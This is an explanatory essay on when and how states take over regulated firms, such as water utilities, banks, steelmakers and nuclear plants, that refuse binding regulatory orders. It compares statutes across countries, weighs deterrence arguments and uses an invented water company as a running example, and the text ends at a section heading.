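# State Step-In Powers When a Regulated Firm Refuses a Binding External Decision

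## What it means for a state to step in

A step-in power is a legal power for the state, or someone it appoints, to run all or part of a private firm without the firm's consent. Governments tend to hold such powers over firms that provide services people cannot go long without, such as water companies, power suppliers, railways and banks. During a step-in, the firm normally continues to exist and its shareholders keep their shares, but they lose control over how the business runs. States have taken over firms in many kinds of trouble, and one of the less common uses is against a firm that can carry out an outside body's binding decision but refuses to.

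A state steps in after an external body, such as an arbitrator, regulator or standards authority, decides that a firm must do something or stop doing it, and the firm refuses. By then, lesser sanctions have failed, or the authorities can see that they would hurt the public more than the firm. The state takes control and carries out the decision itself or through an appointee.

Aldermere Water, an invented company, supplies 200,000 people from a single reservoir. Inspectors find cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, in the treated water, and the regulator orders the company to fit a finer filter by 1 March. The board has the money but, after taking legal advice, decides that the filter costs too much and lets the deadline pass. The regulator fines Aldermere, and the board pays because the fine is cheaper than the filter. The regulator could cancel the company's licence,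 but no other supplier has pipes in the district, so the taps would run dry. The state instead appoints its own manager, who buys and fits the filter and runs the works, while the shareholders keep ownership of the company.

Real cases are usually less clear than an open refusal, because the firm may deny that the order binds it, claim that it tried and could not comply, or go to court.

### What makes a decision binding

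A decision binds a firm when the law obliges the firm to follow it. The prestige of the body that made it matters little, so a junior inspector's notice may be binding under a statute even though a famous laboratory's advice is not.

An arbitral award is the ruling of an outsider who has heard both sides of a dispute. It usually binds because both sides agreed in advance to accept it, though a statute can impose arbitration on parties that made no such agreement. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board, a federal agency, settled terms between American employers and unions. Lawfare recounts that Sewell Avery, who ran the mail-order company Montgomery Ward, said in 1942 that he would accept the Board's terms for his Chicago warehouse only if the president personally ordered him to. Roosevelt gave the order, and Avery complied under protest. In 1944 the management ignored a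 Board order to recognise a union, and soldiers enforced a federal takeover, as ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes.

A regulator's order usually rests on a statute that expressly provides for it. Under the *Water Industry Act 1991* (1991), which governs water companies in England and Wales, an enforcement order requires the company "to do, or not to do" whatever the order specifies. These orders can be very specific. The Drinking Water Inspectorate made its *Enforcement Order* (2024) against Southern Water after the company failed to carry out the steps in an earlier notice. The order lists the reservoirs concerned, requires weekly site visits and extra sampling, sets dates by which the company must empty and inspect particular tanks, and requires a completion report, signed by a board director, by 31 March 2027.

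In most industries, standards start out voluntary and become mandatory when a law, regulation or licence condition adopts them. An official ruling that a firm falls short of the standard can then bind it like any other order. English drinking-water regulations, for example, let the Drinking Water Inspectorate serve a notice on a company whose water may be unsafe or unwholesome. Its *South East Water Limited* notice covers the treatment of raw water at Pembury in Kent and followed a report from the company itself. When South East Water failed to comply with a different notice, about cloudiness in water from the same works, the Inspectorate made an enforcement order under the 1991 Act, and a court could enforce that order.

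### Refusal, inability and appeal

A firm refuses a decision when it knowingly fails to carry it out after receiving notice and after any time the law allows for compliance has passed. A firm that cannot comply, or that is lawfully contesting the decision, has not refused.

Appeal is the easier of the two to recognise, because statutes set a timetable for it. The 1991 Act requires the regulator to publish a proposed final order and allow at least 21 days for objections. Once the company has received the order, it has 42 days to ask the High Court to quash it. The company can argue only that the order went beyond the regulator's powers, or that the regulator broke the rules of procedure and so substantially prejudiced the company's interests. No court may hear a challenge to the order's validity by any other route. Aldermere is appealing if its lawyers file on day 40, but refusing if they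 do nothing and the filter is still missing in April.

The Act also distinguishes challenging an order from disobeying it when it sets the grounds for takeover. Serious breach of an enforcement order is one ground on which the High Court can remove a water company from its managers' control. But under *Special administration orders made on special petitions* (2024), the section that sets out the grounds, a breach does not count while the company's challenge to the order is before the court. The drafting is uneven elsewhere. A company that appeals against a fine need not pay until the court has ruled, but the section on challenging an enforcement order does not suspend the duty to obey.

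Inability is harder to judge, because the firm knows far more about its own capacity than the regulator does. The order against Southern Water partly addresses this by requiring the company to report, within a month, any reason to think it will miss a date. A company that gave no such warning and then claims it could not comply has a weaker case. Some statutes make liability depend partly on whether the firm could have complied. The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), which lets a British minister give directions to steelmakers, makes disobedience a crime only if the firm has no "reasonable excuse". The 1991 Act gives a water company a defence against people who sue over a breach if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, but not for breaches of the basic duty to supply wholesome water. Aldermere could not use this defence even if the filter's manufacturer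 had gone bankrupt.

A legal ground for takeover may not distinguish between a firm that refuses to comply and one that cannot. Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, lost the investment-grade credit ratings that its licence required. In *Thames Water*, a piece for the campaign group Good Law Project, Douglas (2026) argued that the regulator Ofwat should have ordered the company to restore them, and that the company's "inevitable failure" to do so would have opened the way to a petition for takeover. This is an advocate's reading, and a court might not have found the breach serious enough. But the route he describes would have worked even against a company that was trying its hardest. Such a statute covers refusal, but its use doesn't prove that the firm refused. Whether it did depends on what the firm knew and what it could afford.

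### How a step-in differs from other measures

The table compares the measures by who owns the firm, who manages it, and what happens to the people it serves.

| Measure | Who owns the firm | Who manages it | Does the service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Shareholders | Existing managers | Yes |
| Injunction | Shareholders | Existing managers, under a court's order | Yes |
| Loss of licence | Shareholders | Existing managers, with no right to operate | Only if another firm takes it on |
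| Bail-out | Shareholders, sometimes with the state beside them | Usually existing managers | Yes, on public money |
| Contractual step-in | Shareholders | Lenders or their nominee | Yes, if they cure the breach |
| State step-in | Shareholders, until any sale | The state or its appointee | Yes |
| Nationalisation | The state | Whomever the state chooses | Usually |

A fine makes disobedience more expensive but leaves the choice with the firm. Fines for English water companies are capped at 10% of turnover, so Aldermere's calculation would work only if the filter cost more than that or the regulator fined too lightly. An injunction is a court's order to act or to stop, and defying it is contempt of court, which exposes directors to personal penalties. But the same directors must still do the work. The Water Report, a trade journal, reported that when Ofwat proposed a fine and an enforcement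 order against South East Water over repeated supply failures, the order was to make senior management responsible for fixing the problems. That approach depends on managers being willing to fix them.

Cancelling the licence removes unwilling managers, but customers may lose the service too. British law therefore provides for special administration, in which a court puts an essential company under an administrator who must keep the service running. UK Parliament's *Committee Fact Sheet SAR*, the government's briefing for MPs on water, states that without this regime the service would probably cease. It also distinguishes special administration from a bail-out, in which public money rescues a firm and often its owners and lenders. In special administration the government may lend money to keep the company going, but it expects to recover it, and the fact sheet warns that shareholders and creditors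 are unlikely to get back the full value of their stakes.

A step-in can still end with the owners losing the business. If a water company enters special administration because it cannot pay its debts, the 1991 Act makes rescuing it one of the aims. If the company enters because it seriously breached an order, the stated aim is to transfer as much of the business as necessary to another company, with the administrator running it in the meantime. Aldermere, which is solvent but refuses to comply, would therefore do worse under English law than an insolvent company. Its shareholders would have no promise of getting the works back, although the administrator would have to protect their interests in the sale.

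Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state. In the United States, the Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. People use the word loosely. The Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* notes that the term covers many forms of state ownership and management, and LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* calls special administration "temporary nationalisation". The government's fact sheet rejects that label because ministers would neither own nor manage the company.

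British Steel went through both stages, first government control and then government ownership. In 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye Group, said that it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act. The Act lets the minister direct a steelmaker to keep specified equipment in use. If he considers that the firm has disobeyed, or that it might, he may do anything with that equipment that the firm itself could do, and the law treats his acts as the firm's own. He can also recover the costs from the firm. The Act does not transfer any shares, so Jingye still owned the company while the government ran it. In July 2026 the government took ownership as well, and an independent evaluation was to determine whether Jingye would get any compensation, as Associated Press' *U.K. nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect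 nation’s steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported.

In project finance, "step-in" refers to a right the firm has agreed to. Lenders who finance a toll road or a power station often obtain a contractual right to take the project company's place if it stops performing, and the World Bank's *Lender Issues* defines step-in rights in that sense. The Global Infrastructure Hub explains that the public authority signs a direct agreement with the lenders, promising not to end the project contract until they have had a chance to cure the breach. A state's step-in power does not require such an agreement, but Parliament has used the same term. *Heat networks regulation*, a schedule to the Energy Act 2023, has a part on "step-in arrangements" for the networks that pipe heat to buildings, under which the regulated activity passes from the old operator to a new one.

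Whoever takes charge may have one of several titles, each with a somewhat different job. A temporary manager works beside the firm's managers or replaces them for a limited time. A conservator runs a troubled firm, usually a bank, to preserve it. A receiver takes possession of a firm's property and then runs it, sells it or winds it up. The narrowest intervention is substituted performance, where the state does only the act it ordered, such as fitting Aldermere's filter.

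### Most takeovers had other causes

Most state takeovers on record resulted from insolvency, strikes or war rather than a firm's refusal of a binding decision. Speciality Steel UK, a Yorkshire steelmaker, has been under a court-appointed receiver since August 2025, with the government paying to keep its sites safe and its employees on the payroll. The company had run out of money, as SteelOrbis' *UK government moves towards public acquisition of Speciality Steel UK* (2026) reports, and had not refused a binding decision.

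The American seizures of the 1940s are closer to the subject, but they arose from labour disputes, in which either side may be the one holding out. The United States seized companies in such disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to a passage that WestExec reproduces, and the Independent Institute counts 28 industrial properties, some of them whole industries, that President Truman seized in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946. These totals do not show how many seizures answered an employer's refusal. When the government seized Montgomery Ward in 1944, the management had ignored the Board and the union's members were on strike. Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the seizure.

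Modern law provides more clearly for a firm's refusal, but it has been used less. The Institute of Directors' *Policy Explainer Special Administration Regimes* calls special administration "essentially an insolvency process", although in the water industry breach of an order is a separate ground for it. No water company had been placed in special administration on either ground when ministers considered it for Thames Water in the summer of 2026. Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water* reported that they had shelved the idea for the time being because they worried about a £2 billion bill and the risk of losing in court. In September, the EFRA Committee, the MPs who oversee environmental policy, asked in *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) for clearer conditions for placing a company in special administration because of poor performance.

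## Why a state would take over a firm instead of fining or closing it

A board deciding whether to obey an order can compare what it would spend on complying with what it expects to lose by refusing. The expected loss depends on how much each sanction would hurt and how likely the board thinks the state is to use it. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on punishing companies, gives the economists' version of this rule for crime. A penalty deters only if its cost, multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction, exceeds the expected gain. If a firm stands to gain $1 million and runs a 25% risk, a fine of $4 million merely cancels the gain, so the fine has to be larger than that. For a firm refusing an order, the gain is the money it saves by not complying. It will therefore comply when

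cost of complying < (p₁ × S₁) + (p₂ × S₂) + …

Each S is what one sanction would cost the firm, and each p is the probability that the firm gives to suffering it.

Suppose the filter would cost Aldermere Water 60 units of money. The board thinks a fine of 40 is 90% likely, which adds 36 to the expected cost of refusing. Losing the licence would cost the owners 1,000, but it would also leave 200,000 people without water, so the board thinks it is only 2% likely, which adds 20. The board refuses because the expected cost of refusing is 56, less than the cost of the filter.

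Now suppose the law replaces licence loss with a takeover that would cost the owners 300, including the filter, which the state's manager would buy with the company's money. The water supply would continue, so the board has less reason to think the state would hold back. If the board puts the chance of a takeover at 8%, the takeover adds 24 to the expected cost of refusing, bringing it to 60, the price of the filter. At any higher chance, complying is cheaper. The takeover would cost the owners less than a third as much as losing the licence, but it works because the board thinks it more than four times as likely.

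The result depends on that jump in likelihood. If the board put the chance of a takeover at 6%, the takeover power would add only 18, less than the 20 that licence loss added, and the new law would have weakened the threat. Takeover powers therefore deter better than closure only where governments are much more willing to take over a firm than to close it, and they may not be. After ministers shelved the takeover of Thames Water, for example, the boards of other English water companies could reasonably have lowered their estimates of the chance of a takeover.

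### Why not a bigger fine?

If the board thinks a fine is 90% likely, a fine of 67 would be enough on its own to make the firm comply. A fine is far less drastic than a takeover, so the state has good reason to try it first.

A state sometimes cannot fine a firm enough to make it comply, because statutes cap fines and a firm cannot lose more than it has. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". If a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% risk of getting caught, deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, which it could not pay. Coffee assumes a low risk of getting caught because offenders conceal their crimes, but a firm that openly refuses an order has concealed nothing. The trap therefore affects fewer firms that refuse orders than firms that offend in secret, and the refusing firms it does affect are mainly small companies facing expensive orders.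 His concern that heavy fines harm people other than the offenders applies more widely. A heavy fine lowers the value of the company's shares and makes its debts riskier, and if it threatens the company's survival, managers may lay off junior staff who had nothing to do with the offence. At a water company, it could also use up money for repairs.

Fines can also be small and slow. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, followed 63 homes with a history of harming residents. For violations that did not put residents in immediate danger, the median fine was $350 to $500 a day, although the law allowed up to $3,000. Homes did not have to pay while they appealed, which could take years. Almost half of the homes repeatedly went in and out of compliance. Prosecution has weaknesses too. Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that criminal liability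 could deter American companies but now largely fails, because prosecutors agree to defer or drop cases and courts reduce sentences for compliance plans that did not work.

A takeover, unlike a fine, can also fix the problem when the threat of it fails. If Aldermere ignores a fine, the water still has no filter, but a manager who takes over the works can install one. This matters most with owners who don't respond to incentives at all. Regulators told the criminologist John Braithwaite about nursing-home proprietors who resented government instructions so much that they let the state put them out of business rather than comply, though he met none himself.

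### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator should have a range of sanctions and escalate only as far as it needs to. They draw the range as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, prosecution, plant shutdown or licence suspension, and permanent licence revocation at the top. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement work, and most cases end at the base. The regulator eases off when a firm starts to comply. Game theorists call this tit-for-tat: cooperate first, retaliate if the other side cheats, and forgive when it stops.

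A regulator that has only its harshest sanction is in a weak position. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power over a television station is to withdraw its licence, which would take it off the air. The public would not accept that for ordinary offences, and the station knows it. In the formula, the sanction S is very large but the probability p of its use is close to zero, so their product is small. Regulators of the nursing homes were in much the same position. The harshest federal sanction was expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes that pay for much of the care of the homes' residents. Officials expelled only two of the 63 homes over quality problems, partly because moving frail residents could harm them and there might be no other home nearby.

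The book's pyramid does not include a takeover, but the book says to expect different steps in different industries. For an essential service, a takeover can fill the gap between prosecution and closure. Licence loss can also remain a penalty alongside it. If Aldermere's board still saw a 2% chance of losing the licence, it would need to see only about a 1.4% chance of a takeover for complying to become cheaper. But the board might lower its 2% estimate, because a state that can take over the works has little reason to shut them down.

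Ayres and Braithwaite also drew on a survey of 96 Australian regulators. One group, which they call "benign big guns", had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over commercial banks, but rarely or never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a tall pyramid keeps most enforcement at its base, because firms settle early when they know how far the regulator could go. They say they cannot tell from their data which regulators got better results, and Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, presents the theory as tentative. It is also hard to tell why a power goes unused, since firms may fear it so much that the state never needs it, or may no longer believe the state would use it.

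Research summarised in *Motivating Management* (2005) found that firms respond far more to the legal risk they perceive than to the actual likelihood of sanctions. A regulator can change those perceptions by acting once. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one plant for water pollution greatly increased the regulator's credibility with all plants. If takeovers work the same way, a single successful one could lead several other firms to comply. But Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if a regulator loses in court or backs down the first time it tries its strongest power, it may lose authority everywhere.

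The formula leaves out other reasons firms comply. Many obey simply because an order is the law. Chester Bowles, who worked in wartime price control in the United States, estimated that 20% of firms would follow any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the threat to the cheats was believable. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, found that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed penalties, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. He attributed this to inspections drawing managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked. That explanation does not fit a refusal, because a board that has rejected an order already knows about the problem. The formula should therefore describe refusers better than firms in general.

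### What would justify a takeover

The argument for a takeover is strongest when five conditions hold. The decision should be final, so that the state doesn't enforce something a court may soon overturn. The harm from continued refusal should be serious, because the state can handle a minor breach with fines. The service should be essential, since otherwise the state could close the firm. Milder measures should have failed or be clearly certain to fail. And a competent person or company should be ready to run the business.

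Officials have applied most of these tests to American nursing homes. Federal rules let the state put a temporary manager into a dangerous home instead of expelling it from the public programmes. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) found that officials did so at only 14 homes in six years. Inspectors had found an immediate threat of death or serious injury at 11 of them. The homes averaged 37 breaches of federal standards in the year before the manager arrived, compared with a national average of about eight. Earlier sanctions had failed in several cases, and at four homes officials feared that closure would send residents far away. Officials generally let a home fix the danger itself if it could.

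An owner can refuse the manager and accept expulsion instead, so this is not quite a step-in power. Texas has a version that the owner cannot refuse, but the state needs a court order to use it.

The conditions can also conflict, because the more urgent the harm, the harder it is to wait for a final decision. When residents are in immediate danger, the federal agency allows 23 days to remove the danger, which leaves little time for a full appeal.

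### Objections and replies

Governments often run services badly. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public agencies with private firms providing similar services under American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public agencies were more likely to break the rules, and regulators were less likely to punish them severely. A takeover of Aldermere might therefore replace a defiant operator with a careless one that faces weaker enforcement.

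However, the state would be replacing a company that has refused to make its water safe, so the comparison should be with that company rather than a typical private one. The new manager also need not be a civil servant. These points are convincing for a short job such as fitting a filter, but less so if the state stays for years and has to handle staffing, investment and maintenance. Lenient enforcement would still be a problem, and solving it would require an inspector independent of whoever appointed the manager.

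Finding a competent manager may be harder than the argument assumes. Officials in 23 of the 46 states that answered GAO's questions about temporary management said qualified managers were scarce, and 25 states kept no list of candidates. In one case, state officials proposed a temporary manager on day 19 of the 23-day period, and the federal office decided it was too late to find one. Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that powerful sanctions are expensive and require a capable state. A firm that knows the government has nobody to send will think a takeover about as unlikely as closure. Still, temporary managers brought 10 of the 11 homes they tried to rescue back into compliance, though several later fell out of compliance again.

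A government could also abuse the power. Scholz argues that a regulator's bargaining strength over firms depends on the largest threat it can credibly make. That strength helps the regulator enforce a lawful order, but a minister could use it just as easily to get something the law does not require, such as a lower price before an election or a contract for an ally. Scholz also notes that enforcement varies in intensity across places and over time to satisfy political demands.

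Courts can provide some protection if the law allows a takeover only for refusing a specific, final order, because judges can check whether there was such an order and whether the firm refused it. A history of warnings and fines also makes it harder for the state to invent a pretext. But tight legal conditions do much less to prevent private pressure, because the threat of a takeover can work without any formal step. Commentators called the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows", and a firm that gives in to a hint has no order to appeal against.

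A takeover is hardest to justify when the firm is right. Aldermere's board, for example, might have good evidence that a different treatment would remove the parasite more cheaply. Regulators make such mistakes, and Scholz points out that a rule with the best balance for a whole country will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A fined company can keep refusing while it hopes to prove its case, but its managers lose that option once the state takes over.

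Appealing does not always protect a company from a mistaken order. An English water company can challenge an order only on narrow grounds, so a judge could uphold a lawful order to buy a useless filter. Decisions would bind no one if firms could ignore the ones they thought wrong. That is a good reason to make decisions final, but it does not justify enforcing every one by takeover.

Much depends on which mistake would be easier to repair. Scholz, discussing how closely the state should monitor firms, asks whether a harm is reversible and whether money can make up for it. If the state installs a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, it can repay the company, whereas people fall ill if it waits and the regulator was right. But if the order itself would do something permanent, such as demolishing a plant, the state could take control only to prevent immediate harm and leave the demolition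 until a court has reviewed whether the regulator was right.

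## How refusal becomes a legal ground for takeover

A government needs a statute that allows it to replace Aldermere's managers. Some statutes allow a takeover when a firm defies a decision or turns away an inspector, and they differ mainly in how much else the state must show.

Six laws cover most of the range. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1821* lists 13 grounds for putting a federally insured bank under a conservator or receiver, and two of them involve defiance. California's power over water companies is now *Public Utilities Code section 1826*, which the California Legislature's *The Golden State Energy Act* (2020) renumbered from section 855. India's Industries (Development and Regulation) Act 1951, available on the government's India Code database, applies to factories in listed industries. Colombia's Law 142, which the government's Función Pública publishes as *Ley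 142 de 1994* (1994), covers utilities such as water and power suppliers. England's *Water Industry Act 1991* covers companies like Aldermere. Section 188 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which comes directly after the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2237*, differs because the state uses it after revoking a nuclear plant's licence.

| Law | Trigger | Who finds it | Notice and time to comply | Who takes control |
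|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, defied order | "Any willful violation of a cease-and-desist order which has become final" | Usually the bank's regulator | Charges and a hearing before the order; a national bank need get no warning of the takeover | A conservator or receiver |
| US banks, refused inspection | "any refusal to submit" records or affairs for inspection | Usually the bank's regulator | None in the ground itself | A conservator or receiver |
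| California, water and sewer companies | "unresponsive to the rules or orders of the commission" | The utilities commission | Notice and a hearing; no fixed time to comply | A receiver whom a court appoints |
| India, listed industries | "has failed to comply with such directions" | The central government | None in the section | Any person or body the government authorises |
| Colombia, utilities | Managers "persistan en violar en forma grave" the rules (persist in seriously violating them), or refuse information | The Superintendent of public services | After the takeover, a reasonable time to fix the problem | A trust company, under contract to the Superintendent |
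| England, water companies | Breach of an enforcement order "serious enough to make it inappropriate" to keep the appointment | The High Court | 21 days to object to a proposed final order; 42 days to challenge it | An administrator whom the court appoints |
| US nuclear plants | Licence already revoked, and "public convenience and necessity" requires operation | The nuclear commission | A hearing on request in licence cases | Whoever the commission puts in possession |

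The Colombian entries for timing and control follow the law's original wording, which a 2001 law amended.

### Refusal alone

A bank can be solvent and profitable and still lose control of its business for defying an order. Under the statute as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a regulator must serve a notice of charges before it issues a cease-and-desist order. The notice sets out the alleged facts and fixes a time and place for a hearing. If the order becomes final and the bank wilfully violates it, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, may appoint a conservator "without prior notice or hearings" under *12 USC 203*. The bank then has 20 days to ask a federal court to end the appointment. Its main chance to argue therefore comes before the order. This arrangement suits banks because depositors might rush to withdraw their money if they heard that a takeover was coming.

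The words "willful" and "final" help to separate refusal from inability to comply and from a pending appeal. A bank that tried to obey and ran out of money has probably not violated the order willfully, although insolvency and low capital are separate grounds for takeover. A bank that is still contesting the order in court can argue that it isn't final yet. The statute also protects directors who accept a conservator in good faith from liability to shareholders or creditors for doing so, which gives them less reason to resist. Congress also listed willful violation of an order as a ground in *12 USC 4617*, which covers the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

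California's word, "unresponsive", is looser. It covers an owner who never opens the regulator's letters as well as one who reads them and refuses. The section also lists companies that are unable or unwilling to serve their customers and companies that their owners have abandoned. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has described the list as "three alternative grounds", so unresponsiveness is enough by itself. If Aldermere were in California, the commission would have to give it notice, hold a hearing and find that it had ignored the filter order before it could ask the county's superior court for a receiver.

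The known uses involve companies quite unlike Aldermere. CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Superior Court Action Pursuant to Public Utilities Code Section 855* (2002) sent the commission's lawyers to court over the Ponderosa Sky Ranch Water Company, whose owner, Orville Figgs, also ran it and represented himself. In proceedings against the water company in Yermo, CPUC also cited operational problems that endangered customers' health and safety, so it had evidence of harm even though the wording of Section 855 did not require it. When one person owns and runs a company, it can be hard to tell whether the owner is defiant or has stopped coping, and the commission can call the company "unresponsive" without deciding which.

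California has a similar power over public water systems under *Health and Safety Code section 116665*. A state department uses it, and the section omits the words "after notice and hearing", but the department must still persuade a court to appoint the receiver.

India's government can authorise a takeover of a factory's management without going to court. It can investigate a factory if output or quality has fallen without good reason, if prices have risen unjustifiably, or if the managers are seriously damaging the industry or the public interest. It may then issue directions that set production standards, control prices or forbid practices that would reduce the factory's capacity. Under section 18A, if the government is "of opinion" that the factory has failed to comply, it may authorise anyone it chooses to take over the management.

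The Indian section does not mention intent, so it covers a factory that was unable to comply as well as one that refused. The government may issue directions before its investigation is complete, and disobeying one of those is also a ground for takeover. The first takeover order can last up to five years, and the government may extend it by up to two years at a time, up to a total of 12 more years. A factory could therefore spend 17 years under outside management because it disobeyed an interim price direction. The owner can ask the government to cancel the order once its purpose has been fulfilled, but the government decides whether it has been.

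Section 18A has a separate ground for factories whose managers are causing serious harm, whether or not they have disobeyed anything. The Supreme Court of India considered the wording of that ground in *Shri Ambalal M. Shah And Another v. Hathisingh Manufacturing Co., Ltd* (1961). The government does not have to prove harm when it relies on the disobedience ground.

If refusal alone can trigger a takeover, the firm knows exactly what it must avoid, and a judge need not decide which experts are right about how dangerous the breach was. But breaching a trivial order then counts as much as breaching a vital one. None of the three laws requires the state to try a fine first, and only the bank law requires the order to be final.

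The safeguards before an order differ by country. An American bank gets a hearing on the charges, so someone has already examined whether its conduct was unsafe or unlawful. In India, a direction must follow or accompany an investigation, but the government investigates, writes the direction and later decides whether the factory disobeyed it. Indian law therefore relies much more on the good faith of officials. In all these systems, regulators may take over a firm once a legal ground exists, but they don't have to.

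### Refusal plus harm

In England, breaching an enforcement order can justify a takeover only if the breach is serious enough to make it inappropriate for the company to keep its appointment, which is its licence to supply the area. The High Court must be satisfied of this itself, whereas in California the commission makes the finding and then asks a court for a receiver. The Act does not define "serious enough", so a judge could consider the danger to customers, the length of the breach or the company's attitude. Filing paperwork late probably would not qualify, but Aldermere's refusal probably would, because the missing filter leaves a parasite in the water.

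The ground also covers a breach that is only "likely". If Aldermere's board wrote to the regulator in January to say it would not fit the filter by 1 March, the government could act before the deadline. Acting early is useful when the harm would be immediate, but it means asking a judge to remove managers for something they have not yet done. The firm's own written refusal would be the best evidence for removing them.

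Only the minister, or the regulator Ofwat with the minister's consent, can present the petition to the court. Latham & Watkins' *Pouring Oil on Troubled Waters* notes that a House of Lords committee recommended that Ofwat use these powers more proactively, but ministers' hesitation over Thames Water suggests that Ofwat may not get the political backing it needs. Whoever files a petition needs the court's permission to withdraw it, so a minister would find it hard to file one to frighten a company and then drop it after a private deal.

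One ground for takeover in English law covers a company that obstructs its own replacement. When the regulator proposes to give an area to another supplier, the outgoing company may have to take part in arranging the handover. If it is "unable or unwilling" to do so adequately, the court may put it into special administration. Without such a rule, a company that had lost its appointment could make the handover so difficult that the state left it in place.

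Under Colombia's article 59, the Superintendent, who supervises utilities, may take over a utility when its managers persist in seriously violating the rules that bind them or in breaching their contracts. A single serious violation would not obviously meet that wording, nor would repeated minor ones. The Superintendent does not need to issue an order first, so this power covers persistent lawbreaking generally, including refusing orders that the law requires managers to follow.

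Article 59 also lets the state take over a utility whose managers refuse to help another utility that cannot operate normally, if users would face serious problems as a result. The managers have a defence if they had substantial technical, legal or economic reasons for refusing. Suppose a neighbouring supplier's pumps failed and Aldermere would not open the valve between the two networks. Under the Colombian rule, Aldermere could defend itself by showing that opening the valve would have left its own customers without water, but not by saying that the neighbour was a competitor.

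Under the original Colombian law, when managers or shareholders were to blame for a utility's problems, the Superintendent set a reasonable period for the managers to fix them. If the period ended without a solution, the trust company running the utility had to liquidate it. Presidente de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 556 de 2000* (2000) then applied, where relevant, the country's rules on taking over financial institutions to utility takeovers.

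Under American bank law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, may appoint itself conservator or receiver of a bank on any of 13 grounds, including defiance of an order. But it must first consult the bank's other regulators and determine that the appointment is needed to reduce a loss, or the risk of one, to its insurance fund. The Comptroller could take over a healthy national bank for wilfully violating a final order, but the FDIC acting under this power would have to explain how the violation threatened the fund. The bank has 30 days to challenge the appointment in court, and the judge decides "upon the merits" whether to remove the FDIC.

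Similarly, low capital alone is not always a legal ground for taking over a bank, but it becomes one if the bank also fails to submit an acceptable plan for restoring its capital, or materially fails to carry out a plan that the regulator has accepted. The reason for either failure is irrelevant, so a board that sincerely tried to raise money and found no investors is in the same legal position as one that ignored its plan.

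### Refusal of inspection

Under the American bank statute, defying an order is a ground for takeover only if the violation is wilful and the order is final. Neither condition applies to concealing the bank's books, papers, records or affairs, or to refusing to show them to an examiner. Read literally, the refusal ground would cover a bank that withheld one set of records for a week.

Refusing an examiner access to records is a sensible ground for takeover because the other grounds mostly depend on facts about the bank's finances and conduct, many of which regulators learn from those records. If the only penalty were a fine, a bank hiding its insolvency would have a strong incentive to refuse. Refusal is also some evidence of trouble, since a healthy bank usually has little to gain from hiding its accounts. That evidence is much weaker when the parties disagree in good faith over whether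 a particular examiner may see a particular document. The statute covers examiners and any "lawful agent" of the regulator, so the bank can at least argue that the person it refused had no authority.

Colombian law has a comparable ground, which lets the state take over a utility whose managers have refused to give truthful, complete and timely information to a regulatory commission, the Superintendent's office, or anyone those bodies have made responsible for obtaining it. That would include an outside auditor hired by the regulator. Because the information has to be truthful and complete, handing over doctored accounts may also count as refusal. Función Pública's list of the Superintendent's functions includes requesting documents, carrying out inspections and tests, and taking possession of utilities, so the same official can ask for records and take over the company if its managers withhold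 them.

In England, refusing an inspection is not itself a ground for special administration. If Aldermere refused to admit inspectors, the government would have to show a serious breach of an enforcement order or of one of the company's main duties, or rely on one of the other grounds. India gives its investigators a civil court's powers to summon witnesses and demand documents, but does not make refusal to comply a separate ground for takeover. In California, a water company that ignored an order to produce its records might well count as "unresponsive".

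### Refusal plus an irreplaceable service

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may order someone to take possession of a nuclear plant and operate it after revoking the plant's licence. The commission must find either that public convenience and necessity require the plant to keep running or that the plant is important to the commission's own production programme. It first consults the state or federal agency that regulates the plant.

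Suppose a reactor's owner defied a safety order and the commission revoked the licence. If other power stations could supply the region, the reactor would shut. If they could not, the commission could put another operator in charge until the need passed or a new licence took effect. The owner would lose the licence because of the refusal, but the need for electricity would justify the takeover, so the commission would have the same authority if it had revoked the licence for a reason unrelated to defiance.

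The owner also fares better than under the other five laws in one respect, because section 188 itself requires just compensation for the use of the plant. The provisions on appointing a conservator for a bank contain no equivalent requirement. Under section 188, the government is using private property to maintain the electricity supply, and losing the licence has already penalised the owner for its conduct. But compensation also softens that penalty, and a firm that expected generous payment might worry less about losing its licence.

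Colombian law links revocation to takeover more directly. The state may take over a utility if it has revoked one of the company's permits, licences or concessions and the revocation is a serious sign that the company cannot or will not meet its other obligations. Another ground requires that the service be indispensable to public order or the economy, or to preventing serious harm to users.

### Six steps towards a receiver for PG&E

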